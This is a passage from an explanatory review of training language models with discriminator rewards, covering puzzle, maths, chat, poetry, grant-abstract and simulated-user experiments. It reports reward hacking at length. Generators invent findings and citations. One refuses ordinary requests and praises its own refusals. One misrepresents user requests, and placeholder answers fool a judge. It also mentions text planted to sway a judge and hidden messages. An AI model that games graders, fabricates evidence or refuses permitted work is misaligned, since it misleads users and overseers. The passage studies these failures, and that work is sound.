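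With a shared model, the discriminator adds a moderate amount of time to each step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the generator has to make 24 from four numbers, Cai and colleagues found that a step took 270 seconds with a verifier and 310 seconds with the discriminator, an increase of 15 percent. On DeepMath the increase was 32 percent.

Training with a discriminator takes longer mainly because it needs more steps. A verifier gives correct rewards from the start, but a discriminator's rewards aren't useful until it has learned to tell expert answers from the generator's. On Countdown, the generator needed more steps with a discriminator than with a verifier to reach the same accuracy. If it needed twice as many, for example, training would take about 2.3 times as long in total.

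Essays have no verifier to compare with, so the practical question is whether the amount of computing is manageable. Chi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter generator in about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, with responses of up to 1,536 tokens and a discriminator that outputs a single number. A discriminator that reads two 1,500-word essays and writes out its reasoning would need considerably more computing for each verdict.

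### Instability on long texts

Cai and colleagues got steady training on maths when they used all their stabilising features. On poetry, the rewards of both models still swung up and down, as did the validation score of the 7-billion-parameter generator, although that score rose overall.

The researchers compare this to image generation, where a powerful discriminator can come to rely on temporary quirks in the generator's output. They also suggest that some of the movement may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poetry can be equally good. The same could happen with the transport essays. If economists write both cautious and combative essays, swings between the two might do little harm. But if training stops in the middle of a swing, the generator could end up writing only one kind.

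Bou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a generator to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals. The discriminator's accuracy on new drafts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored drafts stayed high. If the discriminator had been forgetting how to recognise the generator's earlier methods, its accuracy on stored drafts should have fallen too. The pattern fits a generator that kept finding new ways to make its drafts pass as expert work, each of which worked until the discriminator learned to recognise it.

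To soften these swings, they keep two copies of the discriminator. One trains normally, and the other, which supplies the rewards, moves 0.5 percent of the way towards the first at each step. A sudden change in the training copy takes about 138 steps to have half its effect on the rewards. This averaging prevents abrupt changes, but the generator can keep getting high rewards for a new trick for some time after the training copy has learned to detect it. Even with the averaging and a replay buffer, the generator's success at fooling outside judges fluctuated during training. Damani and colleagues likewise say that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

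When quality rises and falls during a run, the result depends on which version of the generator the researchers keep. Cai and colleagues choose the version with the best validation performance, and Chi and colleagues choose the one that GPT-4o scores highest, provided its responses are not too long. Researchers can't easily use the discriminator to choose, because its scores are relative to a generator that keeps changing. They may therefore need an outside judge to decide when to stop training, even if the method doesn't need one for its rewards.

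## What the experiments have found

Researchers have tested discriminator rewards on number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry, chat, poetry, grant abstracts and simulated users. Generators trained with these rewards usually beat fine-tuned ones. The clearest results come from problems with one right answer, because a program can check the answers, but those problems are the least similar to open-ended work such as essays.

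### Number puzzles and mathematics

Cai and colleagues compared their discriminator with a verifier and with four other ways of learning from expert answers. For the Countdown puzzles, GPT-5 supplied the expert answers, and they discarded any puzzle it couldn't solve. For DeepMath, they used the dataset's known answers without its worked solutions. The generators were Qwen2.5 models that could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test problems each solved.

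| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers with added explanations | 12.5 | 48.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.4 | 36.9 |
| Reward for making the expert answer more probable | 2.2 | 49.3 |
| Discriminator | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| Verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 |

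The original model wrote the added explanations itself. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator to prefer the expert's answer to its own.

On Countdown, training with the discriminator produced 94 percent of the improvement that training with the verifier did. On DeepMath it produced 60 percent, and between 55 and 59 percent with two smaller generators. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cai and colleagues write that the method came close to training with an automatic checker, which is fair for Countdown but generous for DeepMath. The discriminator probably made more mistakes on DeepMath because checking an answer there can take as much work as solving the problem, while checking a Countdown answer takes one line of arithmetic. Checking the argument of an essay is harder than checking either kind of answer.

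The discriminator-trained Countdown generator also learned to search for solutions, which the fine-tuned one didn't. Its written reasoning shows it trying a combination, noting that the result is too high or too low, and trying another. The discriminator saw only final answers, so the generator must have developed this search because it led to better answers. It solved 33.1 percent of the puzzles with a limit of 256 tokens, 54.4 percent with 2,048 and 61.3 percent with 4,096, although it had trained with only 2,048. The fine-tuned generator solved 40.7 percent however many tokens it could use.

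### What matching answers can explain

The DeepMath discriminator sees the expert's answer beside the generator's, but the rewards show that checking whether they match would not be enough.

If the discriminator can detect only whether two answers agree, it should always declare a tie. Even when the answers differ, it can't identify the expert's, so a tie earns it a higher reward than a guess. Every draft then receives the same reward, right or wrong, and the generator learns nothing.

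The discriminator therefore also has to identify the expert's answer when the two differ. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, the generator receives an average of 0.2 for a wrong answer and the tie reward of 0.6 for a right one, and this difference is a useful signal. Seeing both answers still helps a great deal, because the discriminator only has to choose between two options, one of which is almost certainly correct, instead of solving an open problem. When the discriminator judged answers one at a time, the smallest generator reached 36.9 percent, no better than the 37.7 percent it reached with the probability reward, which uses no discriminator.

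The discriminator declared a tie on about 70 percent of pairs, but the finished generator solved only 41.3 percent of the test problems. Unless the training problems were much easier than the test problems, many of those ties must have given wrong answers the same reward as right ones. This may explain part of the gap between the discriminator and the verifier.

Two essays on free public transport will always differ, and the difference isn't evidence that either is wrong. The accuracy figures on DeepMath are therefore weaker evidence that the method would work on essays than they appear to be.

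### Judging one answer at a time

Bou and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a discriminator can grade a draft without seeing the expert's answer alongside it. Their discriminator reads the prompt and one answer, and immediately outputs the probability that the answer is a reference. They tested it on three tasks with known answers, and used those answers only to measure the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best discriminator they tried.

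| Task | Generator | Discriminator | Fine-tuning | Verifier reward | Discriminator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 0.5 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| Countdown, written as a Python program | 1.7 billion | 32 billion | 44.9 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Working out a molecule's formula from a text code | 8 billion | 32 billion | 94.5 | 67.9 | 81.6 |

A learned reward can beat a perfect verifier because it can rank wrong answers, which a pass-or-fail verifier scores the same. The discriminator gave higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to correct. This probably helped most in the chemistry task, where the generator's accuracy was low at first.

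The comparison favours the discriminator, though, because Bou and colleagues trained with it for longer than with the verifier, and most of the discriminators were much larger than the generators. With a discriminator the same size as the generator, accuracy was 86.1 percent on multiplication and 71.8 percent on Countdown. On the chemistry task, plain fine-tuning beat every kind of reinforcement learning.

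These results answer the objection about matching, but the tasks suit the method better than essays do because their answers, such as the product 12,345,678, have no style. Once the generator has learned the right format, the discriminator can tell its answers from the references almost only by detecting errors, so identifying the source requires checking whether the answer is correct. In an essay, a false statistic is one of hundreds of differences from expert work, and many of the others are easier to detect.

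### Imitating GPT-5 in chat

Chat is closer to essay writing because a question can have many good answers. Chi and colleagues trained five generators to imitate GPT-5-Chat and tested them on 500 held-out prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt and then scored each generator's response against that answer.

| Generator | Before training | Fine-tuning | Discriminator |
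|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The discriminator-trained generators also beat the fine-tuned ones in all 15 comparisons on three other sets of prompts. On one of those sets, Dolly, fine-tuning made all three Qwen models worse.

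The size of these gains is hard to interpret. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, only 1.7 points above the untrained 14-billion-parameter model and slightly below the trained one. A model this small is unlikely to have become better than its teacher by imitating it. GPT-4o probably either couldn't distinguish reliably between answers at this level or rewarded some habit that the trained model had picked up.

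The human comparison is therefore more convincing. Annotators compared responses from three of the discriminator-trained generators with those from the original and fine-tuned versions. In almost every comparison, the discriminator-trained generators won more than 50 percent of the time and lost less than 30 percent. *Persistent Negatives*, a later paper from Meta, reran the method and found a less consistent advantage.

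Two features of this experiment limit what it can show about essays. Every expert response came from one model, whose habits are probably more uniform than those of twelve economists. Responses also couldn't exceed 1,536 tokens, which is too few for most 1,500-word essays.

A small simulation in the same paper raises a further concern, that discriminator training may narrow the range of outputs. Chi and colleagues trained a very simple generator, which could produce only one cluster of outputs, to imitate a teacher that produced several. Fine-tuning spread the generator's outputs across all the clusters, while discriminator training concentrated them where the generator could match the teacher well. The researchers consider this concentration an advantage for imitation, and it may well produce better individual responses. But a generator of transport essays that behaved this way could write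 convincingly against free transport and never argue for it.

### Poetry

The poetry experiment by Cai and colleagues used human experts on a task with no right answers. GPT-5 compared the generator's poem with the published one for each of 256 test prompts. It also scored each generated poem on its own, and the researchers converted these scores to a 0–100 scale.

| Training, 7 billion parameters | Score | Wins against the published poem |
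|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert poem more probable | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| Discriminator | 77.3 | 25.0% |

These percentages correspond to 64 wins for the discriminator-trained generator, 15 for the fine-tuned one and 3 for the original. The share of wins also grew with the generator's size, from 7.8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2 percent at 3 billion and 25.0 percent at 7 billion.

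The reward based on the expert text's probability was the best alternative on DeepMath but hardly improved the poems. It ties the generator to one exact wording, which is a much bigger limitation for a poem than for a short mathematical answer.

GPT-5's role in the evaluation makes the result less certain. It wrote each prompt from a published poem, selecting which features to describe, then judged the generated poem partly on how well it followed that prompt. In one published example, the trained generator first turns the prompt into a plan that calls for sensory details, free verse and an implied departure. Some of the improvement may come from following GPT-5's prompts more closely, and a single overall score can't separate that from better poetry.

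The result is more credible because GPT-5's scores were never part of the reward, so the generator couldn't learn GPT-5's preferences directly, as it could have if an LLM judge had provided the reward. GPT-5 may also have recognised some of the published poems, which would have made them harder to beat. The experiment is good evidence that a discriminator can improve open-ended writing, but poets would need to read the poems blind to confirm by how much.

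### Scientific abstracts

None of these teams trained a generator on essays, research syntheses, reviews or legal argument, and Cai and colleagues leave long-form scientific writing to future work. Bou and colleagues tested the nearest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals. An abstract must explain why a problem matters, propose a hypothesis and justify a set of experiments, so it contains an argument, though the published examples are about a third as long as the transport essay.

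The generator was Qwen3-32B, which received only the title of each proposal. The references were about 20,000 real abstracts from 2026. To test the results, Bou and colleagues showed a title with one real and one generated abstract to people who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one, and asked which was generated. They gave the same task to five LLM judges. An evaluator that can't tell the abstracts apart should choose wrongly 50 percent of the time.

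| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | LLM judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after discriminator training | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | 4% or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The result with LLM judges is striking because a fine-tuned version of the same generator fooled them only 4 percent of the time. The result with humans is less certain. The trained generator's 55 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 points either way, so chance could explain part of the improvement from 44 percent.

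The table also shows that fooling an expert isn't the same as writing well. Before any training, Qwen3-32B fooled more experts than three much stronger models did. The stronger models may have written abstracts that were just as good but had a more recognisable style.

A more serious problem is that the generator had only a title to work from, so it invented the findings in its abstracts. Bou and colleagues found that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. But one of these abstracts reports that a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed an existing drug candidate in mice, and nobody had run that experiment. The discriminator rewarded the generator for including preliminary results because real abstracts include them, and it had no way to check whether they were true. Bou and colleagues suggest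 giving real results to both models. For the transport essay, that would mean providing the traffic and fare data so that the discriminator could check the essay against them.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether the generator's outputs would stay varied. The prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and all 5,000 references were biomedical. With a co-trained discriminator, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its original level.

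Bou and colleagues compared this with a reward from Claude Haiku 4.5, which they didn't train. Haiku was given a real abstract next to each generated one, and its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Any one of them might look like real research, and the repetition is obvious only to someone who reads several. Tests that show an evaluator one pair at a time don't require reading several.

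### Simulated users

A simulated user's messages are much shorter than an essay, but the two studies that trained such simulators measured resemblance to humans in several ways.

Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80 percent of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and at least one of three detectors classified it as human. Of the conversations their model simulated, 46.2 percent were valid, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator and 80.2 percent for real users.

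Most of the gain came from staying on task. The fine-tuned model they started from already produced 27.8 percent valid conversations, and the reward included LLM judges' scores for covering the task as well as the discriminator's verdict. The detectors' average scores show what happened to naturalness, where 100 means certainly human:

| Detector | Fine-tuned start | Trained without the discriminator | Trained with it | Real users |
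|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new discriminator trained to recognise that one simulator | 25.3 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| A discriminator trained on many simulators | 50.7 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram, a general AI-text detector | 50.7 | 34.4 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

The finished simulator scored lower for naturalness than its starting point on two of the three detectors. The discriminator in the reward mainly limited the damage from the other rewards. The first row also shows that a new discriminator could still recognise the simulator easily, so the simulator was far from matching real users. Regular retraining had not brought the game anywhere near its theoretical endpoint.

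Wang and colleagues trained a model using rewards from a prompted LLM judge, then showed people two replies, one real and one generated, and asked which a particular user had written. In chat, people picked the generated reply 57 percent of the time when it came from this model, compared with 49 percent for a fine-tuned model. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50 and 41 percent.

The two studies seem to disagree about LLM judges. Gul and colleagues found that rewards from such judges made their simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward. Different tests may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' readers judged one reply at a time, and in chat they couldn't distinguish even the fine-tuned model's replies from real ones. A detector trained on thousands of examples can pick up a habit that looks unremarkable in any single reply. Wang and colleagues also used a much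 more detailed judging prompt, a penalty for unusual lengths and a limit on the reward, any of which could have helped.

Even if a reader can't tell which essay is machine-written, the generator may not match the experts, because a program might still detect the difference.

### How researchers chose the version to report

The published scores also depend on how the researchers chose which version of the generator to report, and most chose it with an outside measure. Cai and colleagues used the verifier to choose it for mathematics, and GPT-5's score is the only measure they describe for poems. Chi and colleagues had about 48 saved versions to choose from, using GPT-4o's scores. For their tasks with known answers, Bou and colleagues reported each generator's best accuracy on the held-out problems.

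Choosing the best of many measurements overstates performance, because the highest score is partly luck. On multiplication, Bou and colleagues chose the best of 12 measurements of the generator, taken every 250 steps over 3,000 steps. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all 12 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 1.3 points too high on average. The discriminator's advantage over the verifier on that task was 1.1 points. The verifier's result was also the best of several measurements, but its run was shorter, so it had fewer chances for a lucky score.

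This effect is too small to explain the larger gains, such as 57.5 percent against 49.3 percent on DeepMath. Selection matters more when quality rises and falls during training, as it did in the poetry run. Without an outside measure to find the real peak, someone might stop when quality is low. The generators were trained without a verifier or LLM judge in their rewards, but the published scores show what the method achieves when one is available to choose the version.

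Someone training a generator on transport essays might have no such measure. The simplest option is to fix the number of training steps in advance and keep the last version. A trial run on a related task with known answers could suggest how many steps to use, along with the other settings. Averaging the weights of the last few versions might also reduce the risk of stopping at a bad moment, though it could fail if those versions behave very differently.

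A second approach uses expert essays held out from training. The trainer can train a new discriminator for each of a few saved versions of the generator, using the same amount of data each time, and keep the version whose essays are hardest for its discriminator to tell from the experts'. This is similar to the strictest test that Gul and colleagues used. It requires no grader, but it measures only resemblance to the experts, so it would probably miss invented evidence if the generator presents it the way the experts present evidence.

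The third is to ask an economist to compare essays from two versions blind. With two essays for each of 30 prompts and half an hour per essay, this would take 30 hours. The share of wins would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the economist would have to prefer one version on at least 21 of the 30 prompts to make chance an unlikely explanation. That is enough to detect a collapse or a large improvement, but not to choose between neighbouring versions.

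## How the generator can game the discriminator

A generator games a discriminator when its essays score higher without getting better. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because some of the generator's many drafts happen to exploit an error in the discriminator, and the training update makes such drafts more likely. These errors have four main causes, and one essay can exploit errors with different causes.

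| Cause | What a generated transport essay might do | Why its score rises |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed target | Include a table of costs whether or not it helps | The discriminator learned that tables suggest an expert, and nobody retrains it when they become too common |
| Surface cues | Copy the vocabulary and paragraph lengths of a journal article | These are easier to detect than a good argument |
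| Claims the discriminator can't check | Cite a passenger survey that doesn't exist | The false citation looks like a real one |
| Text that acts on the judge | Add a note praising the essay | The judge treats the note as information about quality |

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, classify reward hacking by what it exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment. A programming agent exploits the environment when it rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. A generator that only writes essays has no tests to rewrite, but it can exploit the other three. The survey traces these to grades that compress many qualities into one number. A fabricated argument can then get the same score as a valid proof, and it is usually easier to produce.

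### Training against a fixed target

Chi and colleagues tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They fine-tuned a generator on GPT-5's responses for one pass over the data, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator for two passes to distinguish the generator's responses from GPT-5's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator on its scores. In the comparison run, they trained the two models together throughout.

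After about 300 steps against the frozen discriminator, the generator was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. GPT-5's responses to the main test prompts average 329 tokens. The co-trained generator stayed stable for thousands of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of gaming.

The frozen discriminator is more likely to have rewarded something a long response can contain more of, such as extra points or examples, than length itself. The paper's fine-tuned generators averaged between 318 and 329 tokens on the main test prompts, almost the same as GPT-5, so length would have revealed little about a response's source. The discriminator would also have had few 1,300-token responses in its training data from which to learn that adding more can make a response worse.

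Co-training didn't fully control response length either. The co-trained Qwen generators averaged 414 to 439 tokens on the same prompts, 26 to 33 percent more than GPT-5. A good discriminator should have penalized such a consistent difference. These figures may understate the problem, because the researchers considered response length when choosing which version of each generator to report.

Freezing the discriminator isn't always this harmful. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, it did little damage once they removed length from the discriminator's inputs. Freezing is most dangerous when the discriminator responds to a property that the generator can increase easily and almost without limit.

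A fixed grader can fail even on problems with known answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained generators on mathematics with several verifiers and regularly compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on responses to 1,000 questions. When the verifier was a language model fine-tuned for the job, the reward and GPT-4o's verdicts diverged sharply after about 450 iterations. They stayed close with a rule-based verifier and with a model that had not been fine-tuned as a verifier. Specialized training can therefore make a grader easier to exploit, and discriminators are also trained specifically to grade.

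### How co-training removes a trick

Suppose 10 percent of the economists' essays include a table of costs, but only 2 percent of the generator's do, and tables are unrelated to the essays' other qualities. A discriminator that makes the best use of this one property gives an essay with a table a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83. If the trainer freezes the discriminator, the generator can put a table in every essay and score 0.83 every time.

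A co-trained discriminator would lower the score as tables spread:

| Share of generated essays with a table | Score with a table | Score without a table |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The main argument for co-training is that a trick raises the generator's score most while it is rare, because the more the generator relies on it, the more clearly it marks an essay as generated. Once more than 10 percent of the generator's essays include the table, leaving it out scores higher. The same argument applies to any surface cue the discriminator can detect, including ones nobody anticipated.

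When Damani and colleagues trained a generator with a flawed verifier and a co-trained discriminator, cheating rose around step 30, then quickly fell to almost nothing. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as the generator's work, but they caution that this won't always happen.

Some forms of gaming are so unlike human writing that a discriminator should catch them easily. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write stories from rubric-based rewards. Its stories contained stray symbols and non-English tokens, and a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The grader missed these faults. The paper's method, which adds pairwise comparisons and a training curriculum, reduced the repetition score to 7.5. A discriminator trained on published stories could also catch the stray symbols, since published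 stories almost never contain them.

Even with co-training, the discriminator takes time to learn to detect a new trick, and it needs something like a replay buffer to keep old tricks from returning. A related method is to retrain a reward model repeatedly on new human feedback. According to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, this slows this kind of gaming, but each round helps less than the one before.

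### Text that acts on the judge

When a language model grades an essay, the essay becomes part of its prompt, so sentences in the essay can influence how the model grades it. For example, a generated essay about transport might end with a note that a panel of economists has already approved it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how far a generator can game its judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three generators against each kind of judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the generators' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

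Most generators trained with judges that scored immediately eventually got the maximum score from those judges, while their gold-standard scores fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters delayed this but didn't prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold-standard model solved the problem.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama generator trained with the reasoning judges stopped doing its tasks, even as its scores from the gold-standard model rose along with the training reward. Those scores had made the reasoning judges seem much better. The generator refused ordinary requests, then added false statements about the rules and praise for its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern consistently across the roughly 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to target the pattern, but the judge still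 failed to detect it.

The outputs also misled a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark graded here by GPT-4.1, the same generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons but scored 39 percent on the harder general prompts. Another Llama generator, trained with a judge that compared two responses, scored 91 percent on creative writing and 86 percent on the harder prompts, partly by misrepresenting what the user had asked for. The effect depended on the generator, since two Qwen models trained with the single-response reasoning judges did not score as high.

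Here a trick learned from a 4-billion-parameter judge also worked on two much larger models from OpenAI, which weakens a common safeguard. Researchers often check a discriminator-trained generator with a separate LLM judge because they assume a trick that works on one grader will fail on another.

The judges' agreement with the gold-standard model before generator training did little to predict how generators would game them. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. Generators trained against the first earned high scores from the gold-standard model by writing misleading text, while those trained against the second earned high scores only from their own judge. The first version had learned from the gold-standard model's written reasoning, so it may have shared more of that model's weaknesses. A discriminator's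 accuracy on a fixed set of essays has the same limitation, because the set contains few of the texts that the generator will produce during training.

A discriminator trained alongside the generator should handle this trick better than the judges did. Economists don't refuse the assignment or attach praise to their essays, and every generated draft comes labeled as generated, so the discriminator would quickly learn to treat such text as strong evidence that the generator wrote it. The judges in the study stayed fixed during the generator's training and never received labels showing that they had been misled. A discriminator would lose this protection if it were frozen too.

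### A judge that supplied the missing answer

Showing a grader the expert's work can create a different weakness. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter generator to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question drawn from a published paper. An LLM judge received the question, the generated idea and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's main method and 0 otherwise.

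In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes over the data, then climbed to almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The generator had learned to submit a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning about the answer, then compared its own idea with the abstract and found a match. The rising reward looked like successful learning, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading responses that had received a 1.

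The researchers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and tested different designs on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. When a judge decided in a single step, 85 percent of the ideas it accepted were real matches. With the final design, in which two models debate each idea and a third decides, every accepted idea was a real match.

That perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The final judge accepted only 30 percent of the ideas that deserved a reward, and the published figures imply that it accepted about 17 of the 177. With no errors in 17 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 16 percent. The test set included some gamed responses from earlier runs, but a generator in training will keep producing responses unlike any of them.

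The pairwise discriminator of Cai and colleagues also reads an expert's answer next to the generator's. A blank answer wouldn't fool it for long, because its task is to identify the expert and experts don't submit blank answers, but a vague answer might. Suppose a generated essay refers to "the familiar effect on car traffic" without explaining it, and the economist's essay explains that most new bus passengers used to walk. The discriminator could read that explanation into the generated essay and credit it with an argument it never makes. Judging each essay alone removes this risk but gives the discriminator less to compare the essay with.

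### Differences the discriminator can't detect

Co-training can remove only the differences that the discriminator can detect. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives two examples. If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle correctly and the generator doesn't, the discriminator can tell them apart by checking the grid. If generated pictures contain hidden messages that the discriminator can't find, training doesn't discourage them.

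In a transport essay, a discriminator can easily check the sums in a cost table. It has more trouble detecting a citation to a survey that doesn't exist, unless it can look the survey up. Many fallacies fall in between, because a discriminator may notice them in some essays and miss them in others.

Occasional detection may not be enough. Suppose an essay scores 0.5 without a precise passenger figure and 0.6 with a plausible one, but 0 if the discriminator recognises the figure as invented. If it recognises inventions with probability q, an invented figure earns an average of

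0.6 × (1 − q)

Inventing a figure gives the generator a higher average score than leaving it out whenever the discriminator catches fewer than one invention in six. If the discriminator catches one in ten, for example, the generator averages 0.54 for inventing a figure and 0.5 for leaving it out.

Co-training changes these numbers but may not fix the problem. If the generator starts to include precise figures more often than the economists do, the bonus for including one disappears. The generator can then settle on giving figures in the same share of essays as the economists, and in the same places. The discriminator has made the generator match how often experts give figures but has done little to make those figures true. The invented findings in the grant abstracts from Bou and colleagues fit this description.

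The training statistics wouldn't show false citations that the discriminator can't recognise. The discriminator's accuracy could fall to 50 percent even if every citation in the generated essays were still false.

A stronger generator's inventions are harder to detect because it makes fewer mistakes that give them away. A weak generator might invent a survey from a year before the city abolished fares, or quote a percentage that contradicts its own table. Cai and colleagues expect that a discriminator has to be at least as capable as the generator to tell its outputs from the expert examples. They use one model for both jobs, which keeps the two roughly equal in capability as training proceeds.

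A discriminator as capable as the generator may still miss false claims, because the generator can invent a figure in one sentence that takes hours of searching to disprove. If the same model plays both roles, it may also fail to catch its own misconceptions. A model that wrongly believes free fares always reduce car traffic will probably make that claim as a generator and accept it as a discriminator. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators and generators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

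A stronger grader can still be gamed. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a Llama generator misled GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. A generator can try a huge number of responses and keep those that score well, while a frozen grader isn't updated to correct its mistakes.

Better tools can let a discriminator check more claims. With a search engine, for example, it could look up each citation. Originality is harder to check, because a generator can take its whole argument from one obscure working paper, and the discriminator would have to know that paper to recognise the copy. An ordinary judge could ask to see how the generator produced the essay, but showing this to a discriminator would reveal which essay was generated.

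### Work that is easier to recognise than to imitate

A discriminator can also be good at recognising expert work that the generator cannot produce. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addresses this problem in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*.

Suppose the economists have access to a city's ticketing records and base their essays on original analysis of them. The generator has only published reports. The best essay it can write is an honest summary of those reports that admits what they leave open, but the economists almost never write such summaries. Say they do so in 0.1 percent of their essays, while 1 percent contain a botched analysis of the records. If half of the generator's essays are honest summaries and half are botched analyses, an ideal discriminator gives them these scores:

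- Honest summary: 0.001/(0.001 + 0.5) = 0.002
- Botched analysis: 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5) = 0.02

Both scores are very low, but the botched analysis scores ten times as high. Training would therefore push the generator away from writing the most useful essay it can and towards badly imitating an essay that is beyond its ability.

Christiano proposes that the expert also imitate the generator. The economist would make the essay look as much like the generator's work as possible while still writing a good one. The generator is trained to make its essay look like the economist's, and the discriminator is trained to tell them apart. In the example, the economist would stop using the ticketing records and argue from the published reports instead. If the discriminator then recognised the economist by details from private interviews, the economist would leave those out too, provided the essay remained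 good.

The game can train the generator to do whatever it and the expert can both do in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. Arbital calls this the intersection of their abilities and warns that it may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If one can move only by walking and the other only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Similarly, if an economist argues well only from original data and a generator argues well only by combining hundreds of summaries, there might be no good essay that both could write.

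The proposal requires economists to understand what the discriminator reacts to, through detailed feedback, a transparent discriminator, or written explanations. The muddled explanations in the poetry experiment suggest that this could be difficult. The economists also have to keep adapting their work to the discriminator, so existing essays won't do, and Christiano acknowledges that the procedure takes a lot of labour. The proposal assumes that the discriminator can learn to distinguish success from failure. If the discriminator can't recognise false evidence, meeting halfway won't train the generator to stop using it.

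Researchers already do something similar informally. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that they tend to demonstrate tasks that current systems can do, using methods those systems can imitate. Using GPT-5's responses as the expert references has a similar effect, because another language model can imitate GPT-5 more fully than it can imitate an economist with private records. For the transport essays, a simple version would be to give the economists and the generator the same reports and ask both to use nothing else. The economists would lose some of their advantages, but the generator would no longer need to invent data to resemble them.

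Another option is to remove the discriminator and score the generator by the probability it gives to the expert's actual answer, which Arbital calls retrodiction. This avoids the hidden-message problem, but a generator that can imitate experts efficiently may not be able to calculate these probabilities efficiently, and a poor score doesn't show how bad the generator is in absolute terms. For essays, the score would also depend again on one exact wording, which is likely one reason this kind of reward barely improved the poems in the experiment by Cai and colleagues.

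## Where expert-like and good come apart

Even a generator that never exploits its discriminator's errors learns only to imitate the experts. Experts make mistakes and have habits that don't help readers, and there are excellent essays that no expert would write.

### The experts as a ceiling

In the three-essay example, a generator that matched the experts also fabricated as often as they did. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance ceiling, because even perfect imitation reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes. Other training methods can also train a model to match experts. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses self-play fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to favour expert responses over its own, as another form of adversarial imitation.

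The ceiling also applies to rare excellence. Suppose one in 200 essays by economists contains an original argument that changes how other economists see free transport. If the generator produces such an argument in one essay in 2,000, the ideal score for an essay containing one is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0005) = 0.91. If the generator improves until one essay in 20 contains such an argument, the score falls to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.05) = 0.09, and training pushes the generator back towards one in 200.

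An ideal discriminator gives a score of 0 to an essay that no expert could write, however good it is. A generator might reconcile the findings of 300 studies in six languages, which no economist has time to do for a 1,500-word essay. The discriminator would learn to treat such wide reading as a sign of machine writing.

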